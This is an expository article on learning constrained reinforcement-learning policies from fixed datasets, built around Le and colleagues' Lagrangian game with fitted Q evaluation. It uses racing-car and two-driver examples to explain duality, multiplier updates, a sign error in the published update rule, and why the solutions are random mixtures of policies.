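# Lagrangian games with fitted Q evaluation: learning constrained policies from a fixed dataset

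## Learning a constrained policy from a fixed dataset

Batch policy learning under constraints is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Using only a fixed record of past decisions and their consequences, a learner must produce a rule for future decisions that keeps one cost as low as possible while other costs stay under set limits. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) presented what they believed to be the first method for this problem. They treat it as a game between two players, one that proposes decision rules and one that sets penalties for breaking the limits. They use a procedure called fitted Q evaluation to estimate from the record whether the limits hold.

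Learning from existing records is most clearly justified where experiments are dangerous. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the example of ships in the Singapore strait, a crowded waterway with narrow lanes and anchorage zones. Nobody can let an algorithm learn there by trial and error, but historical traffic data exist. Le and colleagues have in mind road driving and power grids, where existing controllers generate plenty of data, much of it from mediocre decisions.

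### States, actions and costs

Our example is a racing car, which Le and colleagues use in their experiments. At each time step the car is in a state x, here an image of the track, and the driver takes an action a, some combination of steering, gas and brake. The next state x′ follows a probability distribution that depends only on x and a, which makes this a Markov decision process. The learner does not know this distribution. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a distribution over actions.

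Each step has a main cost c(x, a). In the race, this combines a small penalty for each unit of time with a reward for each new piece of track, so a low main cost means fast driving. Each step also has constraint costs. The braking cost is 1 when the driver brakes and 0 otherwise, and the lane cost is the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

These costs add up over time, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

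C(π) = E[c(x₀, a₀) + γ c(x₁, a₁) + γ² c(x₂, a₂) + …]

The expectation is over the starting state, the policy's choices and the car's response to them. G(π) is the same sum for a constraint cost g. With γ = 0.99, a driver who brakes at every step has a braking cost of 100, and one who brakes with probability one fifth at every step has a braking cost of 20. Because of discounting, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, so a limit on a discounted sum mostly limits early behaviour.

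C(π) and G(π) are single numbers for a whole policy. To compare actions, one needs the Q function. Q^π(x, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state x and following π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the rest:

Q^π(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[Q^π(x′, π(x′))]

Each kind of cost has its own Q function. Suppose the cost is braking and the car is approaching a bend. If the driver brakes now, the immediate cost is 1 and the expected cost from the next state under the policy is 10. If the driver coasts, the immediate cost is 0, but the car enters the bend too fast and the expected cost from there is 12. With γ = 0.99, the Q values are 10.9 for braking and 11.88 for coasting, so coasting has the higher expected discounted cost despite its lower immediate cost. For the best possible policy, the equation replaces π's next action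 with the one that has the lowest Q value, giving min over a′ of Q(x′, a′). Fitted Q evaluation uses the equation for a given policy, and fitted Q iteration, which proposes new policies, uses the version with the minimum.

### The constrained problem

The task is then to

minimise C(π) subject to Gᵢ(π) ≤ τᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where the thresholds τᵢ are numbers that the designer picks in advance. In the race m is 2, one limit for braking and one for the lane. The three quantities pull against each other, since the fastest line cuts corners and a fast car has to brake hard for bends.

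Constrained Markov decision processes long predate this use of them. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm that minimises long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often each state and action occurs. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, worked out the Lagrangian approach and a related linear programme for total expected cost, which covers the discounted case. Papers still cite Altman's 1999 monograph for the definition. The classical methods assume known transition probabilities and, as Le and colleagues point out, a state space small enough for a linear programme. The racing example meets neither assumption, because its transition probabilities are unknown and each state is an image of 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 numbers.

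Le and colleagues minimise a cost, whereas most of the later literature and nearly all the benchmarks maximise a reward and keep the word "cost" for the constraint. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, maximises expected return subject to an expected cumulative cost of at most κ. Setting the main cost equal to minus the reward and replacing κ with τ converts this to Le and colleagues' form. Benchmarks also tend to add up an episode's costs without discounting, so a threshold of 25 there is not equivalent to a threshold of 25 on a discounted sum.

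### Limits on averages and limits on episodes

G(π) is an expectation, so a policy can meet its limit and still have episodes that far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, where 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but each of those 10 episodes has a cost of four times the budget.

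The limit on the mean gives a little protection. Because costs are non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that a mean of 10 allows at most a tenth of episodes to reach a cost of 100. The illustration meets this bound exactly. The bound is weak, and it doesn't limit the cost of the worst single episode.

Trained policies can also meet a limit on mean cost and still far exceed it in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes cost, on average, between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These algorithms could gather fresh data during training. Most of the policies also broke the limit on the mean, so the range overstates how much is missed by looking only at the mean. Constrained policy optimisation, one of the five, gives a clearer example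 on one of the tasks. Over three training runs, its mean cost was 19, under the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Other kinds of limit exist. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a cap on the total cost that must hold in every episode with probability 1, and a cap on the cost of each step. A limit on an expected sum can stand in for some of these. If every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, without discounting, the expected sum is at least as large as the probability of ever entering such a state, so keeping the sum under 0.05 keeps the probability under 5%. But the two limits are not equivalent, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a closely related pair. A policy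 that enters unsafe states in 1% of episodes and then stays in them for 20 steps has an expected sum of 0.2, well over the 0.05 limit, even though its 1% probability is well within the 5% limit.

Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the expected sum to how easily the constraint cost can be added to the main cost. If the two costs share a discount factor, the expected sum of c + λg equals C(π) + λG(π) for any number λ, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use c + λg as its per-step cost. Probabilities of whole-episode events do not split into per-step terms this way.

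### What changes when the data are fixed

In the batch setting, the learner has a dataset D of n records, each with a state, the action taken there, the next state, the main cost and the constraint costs. Other policies produced these records, and the learner cannot collect more.

The most obvious drawback of a fixed dataset is that the learner cannot test its policy. With a simulator, it could run the new driver for fifty laps and count how often it brakes. Without one, any errors in what it has learned about the track go uncorrected. These errors are worst where the data are sparse. If no logged driver ever entered the hairpin at full speed, the learner can only guess the value of doing so, and a policy that acts on the guess reaches more states that the logs do not cover. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) describes how poor value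 estimates outside the data lead to compounding errors and violated constraints.

The logged behaviour may break the limits. Le and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every constraint, but not that any such policy produced the data, so copying the logs is not a safe fallback. Records of bad driving are still useful because they show its consequences. The constraint also need not have existed when the data was recorded. If the logs contain the brake signal, the designer can decide years later to limit braking and calculate how much braking each old record contains. Le and colleagues call this counterfactual policy learning.

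Checking a limit also becomes an estimation problem, unlike in constrained classification. The method of Le and colleagues grew out of work by Agarwal and colleagues (2018) on fair classifiers. Suppose a bank wants a classifier to approve loans at similar rates in two groups. The bank can check a candidate classifier by running it on every applicant in the training data and counting the approvals. The count is exact for that sample because the classifier's decisions have no effect on who is in it. A driving policy, however, influences which images the car records next. Running a new policy on every logged image would only show how often it brakes in the situations the old drivers met. A driver who coasts into bends would meet other images, at other speeds, and would brake at other moments.

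Estimating C(π) or G(π) for a new policy from data that other policies collected is called off-policy evaluation. Le and colleagues sort the existing approaches into three families:

- Importance weighting takes whole logged episodes and weights each one by how much likelier the new policy was to produce it than the old policy. The estimate is unbiased but often varies wildly. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is under 0.00003. And a new policy with no randomness gives weight zero to any episode in which it disagrees with a single logged action.
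- Direct methods fit a regression model to the data and read the cost off the model. They vary much less, at the price of bias when the model is wrong.
- Doubly robust methods combine a regression model with importance weights.

Fitted Q evaluation is a direct method that estimates the Q function of the given policy and needs no model of how the car moves.

An estimation error matters more when the threshold is small. An error of 2 in a braking estimate may matter little under a limit of 50, but it makes the check useless under a limit of 1. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most earlier offline methods cannot handle the small thresholds that safety-critical uses require.

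### The Lagrangian

The standard way to deal with the limits is to put a price on them. For multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = C(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Gᵢ(π) − τᵢ).

The Lagrangian adds λᵢ to the objective C(π) for each unit by which a policy exceeds limit i, and subtracts λᵢ for each unit by which it stays below. Suppose an adversary chooses the nonnegative multipliers λᵢ after the policy is fixed, to make the Lagrangian as large as possible. If the policy breaks a limit, the adversary can raise that limit's multiplier indefinitely, and the Lagrangian goes to infinity. If the policy meets every limit, the adversary's best choice is to set all the multipliers to zero, and the Lagrangian equals C(π). The policy that minimises the Lagrangian against the worst possible multipliers therefore solves the constrained problem.

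Computation is easier in the other order, fixing the multipliers λᵢ first and then finding the best policy for them, because that inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with per-step cost c + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ. The two orders give the same value if the set of policies is convex and Slater's condition holds. Le and colleagues make the set convex by allowing random mixtures of policies. Slater's condition requires that some policy stay strictly below every limit, Gᵢ(π) < τᵢ for all i. A limit of zero braking fails this condition even if some policy never brakes, because no policy can brake less than that. Le and colleagues suggest raising the threshold slightly in such cases.

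Slack in the constraints also keeps the Lagrange multipliers finite. Suppose a cautious policy stays at least s below every limit and its main cost exceeds the optimum by d. At the optimal multipliers, no policy has a Lagrangian below the optimal main cost. The cautious policy's Lagrangian is at most the optimum plus d minus s times the sum of the multipliers, so that sum cannot exceed d/s. With s = 10 and d = 5, the multipliers add up to at most 0.5. The bound goes to infinity as s shrinks towards zero, which matters for any algorithm that has to cap its multipliers in advance.

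### Why one hand-picked weight will not do

It is tempting to skip all this, choose a λ that looks sensible, and minimise c + λg once. Le and colleagues prove a result that seems to encourage it. If the policy set is convex, Slater's condition holds and the limit actually costs something, then for every threshold there is a weight with the same optimal solution, and for every weight a threshold. But the theorem gives no way to know the weight beforehand, and even the right weight can fail to settle the matter. Take three drivers and a braking limit of 20:

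| Driver | Main cost | Braking cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 30 |
| Middling | 18 | 20 |
| Cautious | 20 | 5 |

The middling driver is the best single driver who meets the limit, but no weight selects that driver. At a weight of 0.3, the totals for the fast, middling and cautious drivers are 19, 24 and 21.5, so the fast driver wins with the lowest total. At 0.5 they are 25, 28 and 22.5, and the cautious driver wins. The switch comes at 0.4, where the fast and cautious drivers tie at 22 and the middling driver has 26. A designer who searches over weights will therefore see the braking cost jump from 30 to 5.

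*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, makes the same point with a one-dimensional example in which every penalty weight gives a solution that either violates the constraint or is needlessly cautious. It adds that one would have to solve the constrained problem first to learn whether it has this shape near the limit. Random mixtures of policies fill the gap between the fast driver and the cautious one, but they do not make a single weight reliable, because at a weight of 0.4 a solver may still return the fast driver, who exceeds the limit by half.

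Tuning also takes a lot of computation. Two limits with 20 candidate weights each make 400 combinations, and each combination needs a training run followed by an off-policy evaluation to check whether the policy meets the limits. In the racing experiments, Le and colleagues found that small changes in the weights sharply changed both the main cost and the constraint costs. Their method adjusts each weight automatically after every round, based on how far the latest policy's estimated constraint cost is above or below the limit.

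## The constrained problem as a game between policy and penalty

Le and colleagues automate the choice of weights by treating the Lagrangian as the score in a game. A policy player chooses π to minimize L(π, λ), while a penalty player chooses the multipliers λ to maximize it. The game is easiest to follow if both players know C(π) and G(π) exactly for every policy and the policy player can find the best policy for any given multipliers.

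A race with two drivers illustrates the game. The fast driver has C = 0 and G = 1, the slow driver has C = 1 and G = 0, and the limit τ on G is 0.25. With a multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is 0.75λ for the fast driver and 1 − 0.25λ for the slow one.

### Who moves first

The constrained problem has the policy player move first:

min over π of max over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

The algorithm uses the easier order, in which the penalty player moves first:

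max over λ ≥ 0 of min over π of L(π, λ)

A player never does worse by moving second, because the second mover can see what the first has done. The policy player moves second in the second expression, so the value of that expression is never larger than that of the first. It can be smaller, in which case solving the easy problem does not solve the hard one.

This happens in the example if the policy player has to name a single driver. Suppose the policy player moves first. If she names the fast driver, who breaks the limit, the penalty player raises λ without bound. If she names the slow driver, the penalty player's best reply is λ = 0 and the score is 1, so the first expression equals 1. Now suppose the penalty player moves first. The policy player will answer with whichever driver has the lower Lagrangian, so the penalty player does best at λ = 1, where both drivers have a Lagrangian of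 0.75. The second expression therefore equals 0.75.

The difference disappears if the policy player can draw a driver at random at the start of each episode, choosing the fast one with probability p. This mixture has C = 1 − p and G = p. It meets the limit when p is at most 0.25, so the best choice is p = 0.25, with a main cost of 0.75. Both orders now give 0.75. The pair p = 0.25 and λ = 1 is a saddle point, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

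The same holds with any number of policies and limits. A mixture's expected cost is the weighted average of its members' expected costs, so L is linear in the mixing weights, and it is linear in λ by construction. Because L is linear in both, Le and colleagues can appeal to von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games, as well as to convexity and Slater's condition, to show that the two orders give the same value. The usual form of that theorem requires bounded sets of choices, and the algorithm's cap on the multipliers bounds the penalty player's choices.

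Allowing mixtures does not make the policy player's task harder, because a best response can always be a single policy, even when the solution of the whole game is a mixture. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian of a mixture is an average over its members, and at least one member must be as good as the average.

### One round of the algorithm

Le and colleagues first state a meta-algorithm, a template that leaves open how each player computes. Round t has four steps.

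1. The policy player finds a best response π_t to the current multipliers λ_t, that is, a policy that minimises L(π, λ_t), by ordinary batch reinforcement learning with the per-step cost c + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ.
2. The algorithm averages the history. The mixture π̂_t gives equal probability to each of the policies π₁, …, π_t, and λ̂_t is the arithmetic mean of λ₁, …, λ_t.
3. The algorithm tests how far the two averages are from a saddle point. L_max is the Lagrangian of π̂_t at the worst multipliers for it, and L_min is the Lagrangian at λ̂_t of the best policy for those multipliers. If L_max − L_min, the duality gap, is at most a tolerance ω that the designer has set, the algorithm stops and returns π̂_t.
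4. Otherwise the penalty player computes λ_{t+1} from the policies seen so far, using a no-regret update.

Step 3 requires another best response, this time to the averaged multipliers. The algorithm uses this policy only for the test and does not add it to the mixture.

The gap is a sensible stopping rule because it bounds the returned policy's main cost, C(π̂). Let π* be the optimal policy for the constrained problem. L_max is at least C(π̂), since the penalty player could set every multiplier to zero. L_min is at most C(π*), since π* meets every limit and so has a Lagrangian no higher than its main cost. A gap of at most ω therefore implies C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + ω. The gap also bounds how far π̂ can exceed a threshold, and this bound shrinks as the cap on the multipliers grows.

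### Why the gap closes

In each round, the penalty player chooses λ_t first, and the policy player chooses a policy after seeing it. The penalty player therefore needs a rule that works against any sequence of policies, and a no-regret rule does. A rule's regret R_T is the total score that the best single λ, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved over T rounds, minus the rule's own total score. For a no-regret rule, R_T grows more slowly than T, so the average regret R_T/T goes to zero.

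The convergence proof is then four lines long. For any policy π,

max over λ of L(π̂_T, λ) = max over λ of (1/T) Σ_t L(π_t, λ)

≤ (1/T) Σ_t L(π_t, λ_t) + R_T/T

≤ (1/T) Σ_t L(π, λ_t) + R_T/T

= L(π, λ̂_T) + R_T/T.

The first line holds because the mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its members' Lagrangians. The second is the definition of regret. The third holds because π_t was a best response to λ_t, so no other policy has a lower Lagrangian at λ_t. The last line holds because the Lagrangian is linear in λ. Since the result holds for every π, it holds for the best response to λ̂_T. This gives L_max ≤ L_min + R_T/T, so the gap is at most the average regret. For the common rules, whose regret grows with the square root of T, the algorithm stops after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ω².

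The proof covers only the averages, so it does not imply that the individual policies π_t converge or that the last one performs well.

### The same scheme in fair classification

These four lines don't depend on states, actions or time. The argument requires a score that is linear in both players' choices, an exact best response for one player and a no-regret rule for the other. The scheme is older than its use for policies. For the two-player view, Le and colleagues cite Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (1999), which studies a player in a repeated game who multiplies each option's weight after every round by a factor that depends on how well that option just did.

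This game is modelled directly on the 2018 work on fair classifiers by Agarwal and colleagues. Two software libraries for fair machine learning, AIF360 and Fairlearn, include their method. The AIF360 documentation describes it as reducing fair classification to a sequence of cost-sensitive classification problems, in which different mistakes have different weights, and returning a randomised classifier. Training a classifier on one of these problems corresponds to the best response, and the randomised classifier corresponds to the mixture π̂. Fairlearn's version also caps the sum of the multipliers and has a threshold for the duality gap.

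In Fairlearn, the user states how much unfairness to allow, and the library derives the cap from that number. It sets the gap threshold automatically from the statistical uncertainty in measuring the classification error. Le and colleagues instead leave both the cap B and the tolerance ω to the designer.

### The multiplier update

The template works with any no-regret rule for the penalty player. Perhaps the simplest is online gradient descent, which adds to each multiplier a small step size times the amount by which the latest policy exceeds the limit. For their main algorithm, Le and colleagues follow Agarwal and colleagues in using exponentiated gradient, a rule from Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) that updates the multipliers by multiplication instead of addition. Its regret grows with √(T log m), where m is the number of limits, while that of gradient descent grows with √(Tm). The difference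 hardly matters with two limits, but with 100, the factor that depends on m is about 2.1 for exponentiated gradient and 10 for gradient descent.

Let zᵢ = Gᵢ(π_t) − τᵢ be the amount by which the latest policy exceeds limit i, negative if the policy stays below it. With step size η, the update is

new λᵢ = B · λᵢ exp(ηzᵢ) / Σⱼ λⱼ exp(ηzⱼ).

The numerator raises the multiplier for each limit the policy exceeds and lowers it for each limit the policy stays below. The division rescales the multipliers so that they add up to B.

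The cap B keeps the set of multipliers bounded, which regret bounds for rules of this kind require. Without it, L_max would be infinite for any mixture that exceeds a limit at all, so the gap test would almost never succeed. With the cap, L_max is easy to compute, because a linear function over multipliers that sum to B is largest when one multiplier equals B and the rest are zero. If the mixture exceeds some limit, L_max equals C(π̂) plus B times the largest excess.

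With a single limit, rescaling the multipliers to a fixed total B would leave the penalty player no choice, because the one multiplier would always equal B. Le and colleagues therefore add a dummy coordinate, number m + 1, whose constraint value is always zero. It holds whatever part of the budget B the real multipliers do not use. If a mixture meets every limit, the worst multipliers for it put the whole budget on the dummy, and L_max equals C(π̂).

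In the racing task, with two limits and B = 10, all three coordinates start at 3.33. If the first driver exceeds the braking limit by 5 and stays 2 below the lane limit, then with η = 0.1 the update multiplies the braking coordinate by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, the lane coordinate by exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and the dummy by 1. After rescaling, the braking multiplier is 4.75, the lane multiplier 2.36 and the dummy 2.88. The next driver therefore faces a larger penalty for braking and a smaller one for leaving the centre of the lane.

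Le and colleagues write that solving the constrained problem exactly requires an infinite B. No finite B is safe for every problem, but one may be enough for a given problem. In the two-driver race, any B above 1 gives the same solution as an infinite B, since the multiplier at the saddle point is 1. With a B of 0.5, the fast driver's Lagrangian is at most 0.375 and the slow driver's is at least 0.875, so the solution is the fast driver, who exceeds the limit in every race.

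A designer can find a safe cap B on the multiplier from a policy with known slack. The slow driver stays 0.25 below the limit. No two drivers differ by more than 1 in main cost, so the slow driver's main cost is at most 1 above the optimum. The optimal multiplier is therefore at most 1/0.25 = 4 by the slack argument for finite multipliers, so B = 4 is large enough.

### A minus sign that should be a plus

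Le and colleagues define zᵢ as the excess over the limit, as above, but print the update with exp(−ηzᵢ) instead of exp(ηzᵢ). The minus sign is wrong because the penalty player maximises, so the update must raise the penalty on a broken limit. The error appears in both the preprint and the published conference version. It also appears in the preprint's appendix, where a gradient descent variant subtracts η times the excess. The sign may come from textbooks, which usually state the rules for a player who minimises a loss, for whom a minus sign is correct.

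With the minus sign, the algorithm fails even on the two drivers. If B = 4, λ starts at 2 and the policy player chooses "slow". The constraint cost is then below the limit, so the printed rule raises λ, which makes the slow driver still more attractive. The policy player therefore chooses "slow" in every round, λ approaches 4, and the duality gap grows from 0.5 towards 1. If B = 1.5, λ starts at 0.75 and the policy player chooses "fast". The constraint cost is then four times the limit, but the rule lowers λ and with it the penalty for exceeding the limit, so the policy player chooses "fast" in every round.

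The theory is unaffected, because the proof uses the regret bound of a player who maximises. The experiments probably used the right sign too. Le and colleagues report that on the racing task their policy broke the braking limit for several rounds and then satisfied both limits, whereas the printed rule would have tended to lower the penalty on braking for as long as the violation lasted. Their project page links to an implementation, and this line is worth checking before building on it.

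The gradient variant in the appendix needs a second correction, which is to set negative multipliers to zero after each step. As written, it only shrinks the vector of multipliers if its length exceeds B. With the sign corrected, a limit that every policy meets easily would get a negative multiplier, and the policy player would then be rewarded for raising that constraint's cost.

### Ten rounds with two drivers

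The two-driver game below uses the plus sign, B = 4 and a step size of 1. The only real multiplier is λ, and the dummy multiplier is 4 − λ. Choosing the slow driver multiplies the ratio λ/(4 − λ) by exp(−0.25), and choosing the fast driver multiplies it by exp(0.75). The policy player prefers the slow driver whenever λ is above 1. The last column gives the duality gap of the averages up to that round.

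| Round | λ | Fast driver's L | Slow driver's L | Answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | slow | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.56 | slow | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.13 | 0.62 | slow | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 0.68 | slow | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.73 | slow | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | fast | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1.51 | 1.13 | 0.62 | slow | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 0.68 | slow | 0.23 |
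| 9 | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.73 | slow | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | fast | 0.13 |

One fast answer raises the ratio by exactly as much as three slow answers lower it, so from round 7 on the game repeats the pattern slow, slow, slow, fast. The share of fast drivers in the mixture approaches one quarter, which is the solution. No single round produces the solution, because each answer is a driver who either breaks the limit or is needlessly slow.

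With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm stops after round 18. The policy player has chosen "fast" in 4 of the 18 rounds, so the mixture has a main cost of 0.778 and a constraint cost of 0.222, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 at the optimum. The mixture is a little too cautious because it includes the "slow" choices from the opening rounds, when the penalty was too high.

If the game continues, the gap levels off just under 0.05 instead of shrinking to zero, because the four multipliers in the repeating pattern average 1.19, not 1. At λ = 1.19 the slow driver's Lagrangian is 0.702, while the mixture's L_max approaches 0.75. A smaller step size makes the final gap smaller but the start slower. With η = 0.1 the gap levels off at about 0.007, but the policy player answers "slow" 44 times before the first "fast".

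### How many rounds the theorem asks for

Theorem 4.1 of Le and colleagues makes this trade-off precise. After T rounds with exponentiated gradient,

L_max − L_min ≤ 2B log(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ²,

where Ḡ is a bound on the constraint cost and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is the effect of the starting point, and it fades as T grows. The second does not depend on T at all. It corresponds to the levelling-off in the example, and only a smaller step size reduces it. To get a gap of ω, Le and colleagues set η = ω/(4Ḡ²B), which makes the second term ω/2, and the first term falls to ω/2 after

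T = 16B²Ḡ² log(m + 1)/ω²

rounds. With B = 10, Ḡ = 1, two limits and ω = 0.1, that is about 176,000 rounds. In each round the algorithm learns two policies, one for the mixture and one for the gap test, and estimates three costs for each. The whole run would take some 352,000 policy-learning runs and over a million cost estimates, compared with 400 training runs for the grid search over hand-picked weights.

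The formula gives an even larger number of rounds for long tasks. Le and colleagues introduce Ḡ as a bound on the constraint cost of a single step, but the proof needs a bound on how far the discounted sum G(π) can be from its threshold. For braking with γ = 0.99, that sum can reach 100, and setting Ḡ = 100 multiplies the number of rounds by 10,000, to about 1.8 billion. A gap of 0.1 would be very strict on this scale, and accepting a gap of 10 instead brings the number back to 176,000.

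The number of rounds is large partly because of a loose step in the proof. Le and colleagues apply the regret bound twice, once to compare the mixture with the worst multipliers and once to compare it with the best policy, so they get a gap of twice the average regret. The four-line argument, which they use for the meta-algorithm, applies the same bound only once and halves the right-hand side of the theorem. The step size can then be twice as large, and a quarter of the rounds are enough, about 44,000 in the first example.

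The rest comes from allowing for the worst possible sequence of policies, and an actual game can end far sooner. For the two drivers with B = 4 and ω = 0.1, the theorem prescribes about 17,700 rounds at a step size of 0.00625. At that step size the gap falls below 0.1 after about 2,600 rounds, and at a step size of 1 it does so after 18. Le and colleagues also departed from the theorem's step sizes in their experiments. On a small grid world they used B = 30 and η = 50. The constraint cost there is the probability of falling into a hole, so Ḡ is 1 and the second term of the bound is 3,000, about a hundred times the largest gap the task allows. The gap they measured still fell quickly towards zero.

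## Why the solution is usually a random mixture of policies

In the two-driver race, the best single driver who meets the limit has a main cost of 1, while a random mixture of the two drivers meets the same limit with a main cost of 0.75. Most problems in which the limit makes a difference have a similar gap, for a geometric reason.

### Policies as points on a plane

Each policy is a point on a plot with its constraint cost G on the horizontal axis and its main cost C on the vertical axis. The fast driver is at (1, 0), the slow driver is at (0, 1), and the limit is a vertical line at 0.25. Policies on or to the left of the line satisfy the limit, and among those, lower points are better.

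A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many such policies, so plotting each one by its costs gives a set of separate points. A mixture's costs are weighted averages of the costs of its policies, so mixing two policies can give any point on the line segment between them. Mixing any number of policies can give any point in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points.

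If the lowest point of the region is to the left of the line, the limit has no effect and one deterministic policy is optimal. Otherwise the optimum is where the line crosses the region's lower edge. This edge consists of straight segments that meet at corners, and each corner is a deterministic policy. The designer picks the threshold without knowing where the corners are, so the line will hit one only by coincidence. It usually crosses a segment between two corners, at a point that only a mixture of policies can reach.

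In the earlier example with three drivers and a braking limit of 20, sending out the fast driver 60% of the time and the cautious one 40% of the time gives the same braking cost as the middling driver, but a main cost of 14 instead of 18.

A random mixture is unnecessary when no single state ever has positive probability, for instance because the car's starting position varies continuously. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that deterministic policies are then enough, even with several criteria. The policy can use the state in place of a random draw, for example by driving fast from a quarter of the starting positions and slowly from the rest. But minimising c + λg does not favour this policy. If the position doesn't affect the costs, one way of driving is better from every position at almost any λ.

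### Why no multiplier returns the mixture

For a fixed multiplier λ, all points with the same Lagrangian lie on a line with slope −λ. We find a best response by sliding this line down until it just touches the region, which for almost every λ happens at a corner. In the race, the exception is λ = 1, where the line lies along the whole segment, so both drivers and all their mixtures tie. The right mixture is one of these best responses, but minimizing the Lagrangian doesn't single it out. Fitted Q iteration returns a deterministic policy anyway, because it takes the action with the lowest Q-value in each state.

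So knowing the optimal multiplier isn't enough. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only playing all three equally often yourself leaves the opponent with no way to profit by changing strategy.

This is also why the latest policy in the ten-round game kept changing while the average settled. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1, but the policy still jumps from one driver to the other. A designer who kept only the latest policy would get the slow driver after round 9 and the fast driver, at four times the limit, after round 10.

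*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no single policy the method produces works. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. But if both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to return to the base at every opportunity, so the robot spends half its time there. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the best response is to stay in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy is a best response.

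When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the multiplier updates on this problem, the robot's policy in the first region switched between always leaving and always staying, but on average the robot spent the required third of its time there. They saw the same switching when they replaced the exact best response with small gradient steps, but the policy then lagged behind the multiplier by thousands of rollouts, which made the temporary violations larger.

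### Three ways to randomise

Le and colleagues randomise only once, at the start of each episode. This differs from picking a random action in each state, and confusing the two can be dangerous. It also differs from switching between behaviours on a schedule.

Suppose the fast driver enters a chicane at speed and brakes hard inside it, while the slow driver enters slowly and has never had to brake there. Choosing one driver at random for the whole race, with probability 0.25 for the fast driver, is safe in the chicane. Choosing again at every step is unsafe, because the fast driver may enter at speed and the slow driver may then take control and not brake. This happens with probability 0.25 × 0.75, or in about 19% of races.

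A correct conversion uses occupancy measures. The occupancy ν(x, a) of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits state x and takes action a there:

ν(x, a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ · 1{x_t = x, a_t = a}]

The policy's expected cost is the sum of c(x, a)ν(x, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected cost for every cost function. The occupancy of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' occupancies. Call this average ν̄, and let a new policy take action a in state x with probability

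π′(a | x) = ν̄(x, a) / Σ_b ν̄(x, b).

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that π′ has exactly the occupancy ν̄. The discounted visits to any state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Once the action probabilities are fixed, these equations have only one solution, and ν̄ satisfies them. Only the fast driver reaches the chicane at speed, so the formula makes the car brake there with probability 1. In states that both drivers visit, the formula weights each driver by his mixing weight times how often he is there. If the fast driver visits a state three times as often as the slow one, and their mixing weights are 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, the new policy follows each of them half the time in that state.

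Choosing a random action in each state can therefore always replace drawing one policy per episode, as long as only expected discounted sums matter, all costs share a discount factor and the distribution of starting states stays the same. The last condition is restrictive because the best action probabilities can depend on where episodes start. In a two-state example from the same post, the best policy stays in the left state with probability 1/3 if 60% of episodes start there, and with probability 3/4 if 80% do. The policy tuned to 60% breaks the limit at 80%. In the batch setting, the learner also doesn't know the occupancies and would have to estimate them from the logs.

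The conversion preserves averages but can change individual episodes a great deal. For example, a driver might brake at every step in a fifth of episodes and never brake in the others. With γ = 0.99, the braking cost is 100 or 0, with a mean of 20. If braking has no effect on later states, the converted policy brakes with probability one fifth at every step. Its mean is also 20, but the standard deviation falls from 40 to under 3. The standard deviation doesn't fall if the only real choice is a fork at the start of the race, because the converted policy then also makes one random choice per episode.

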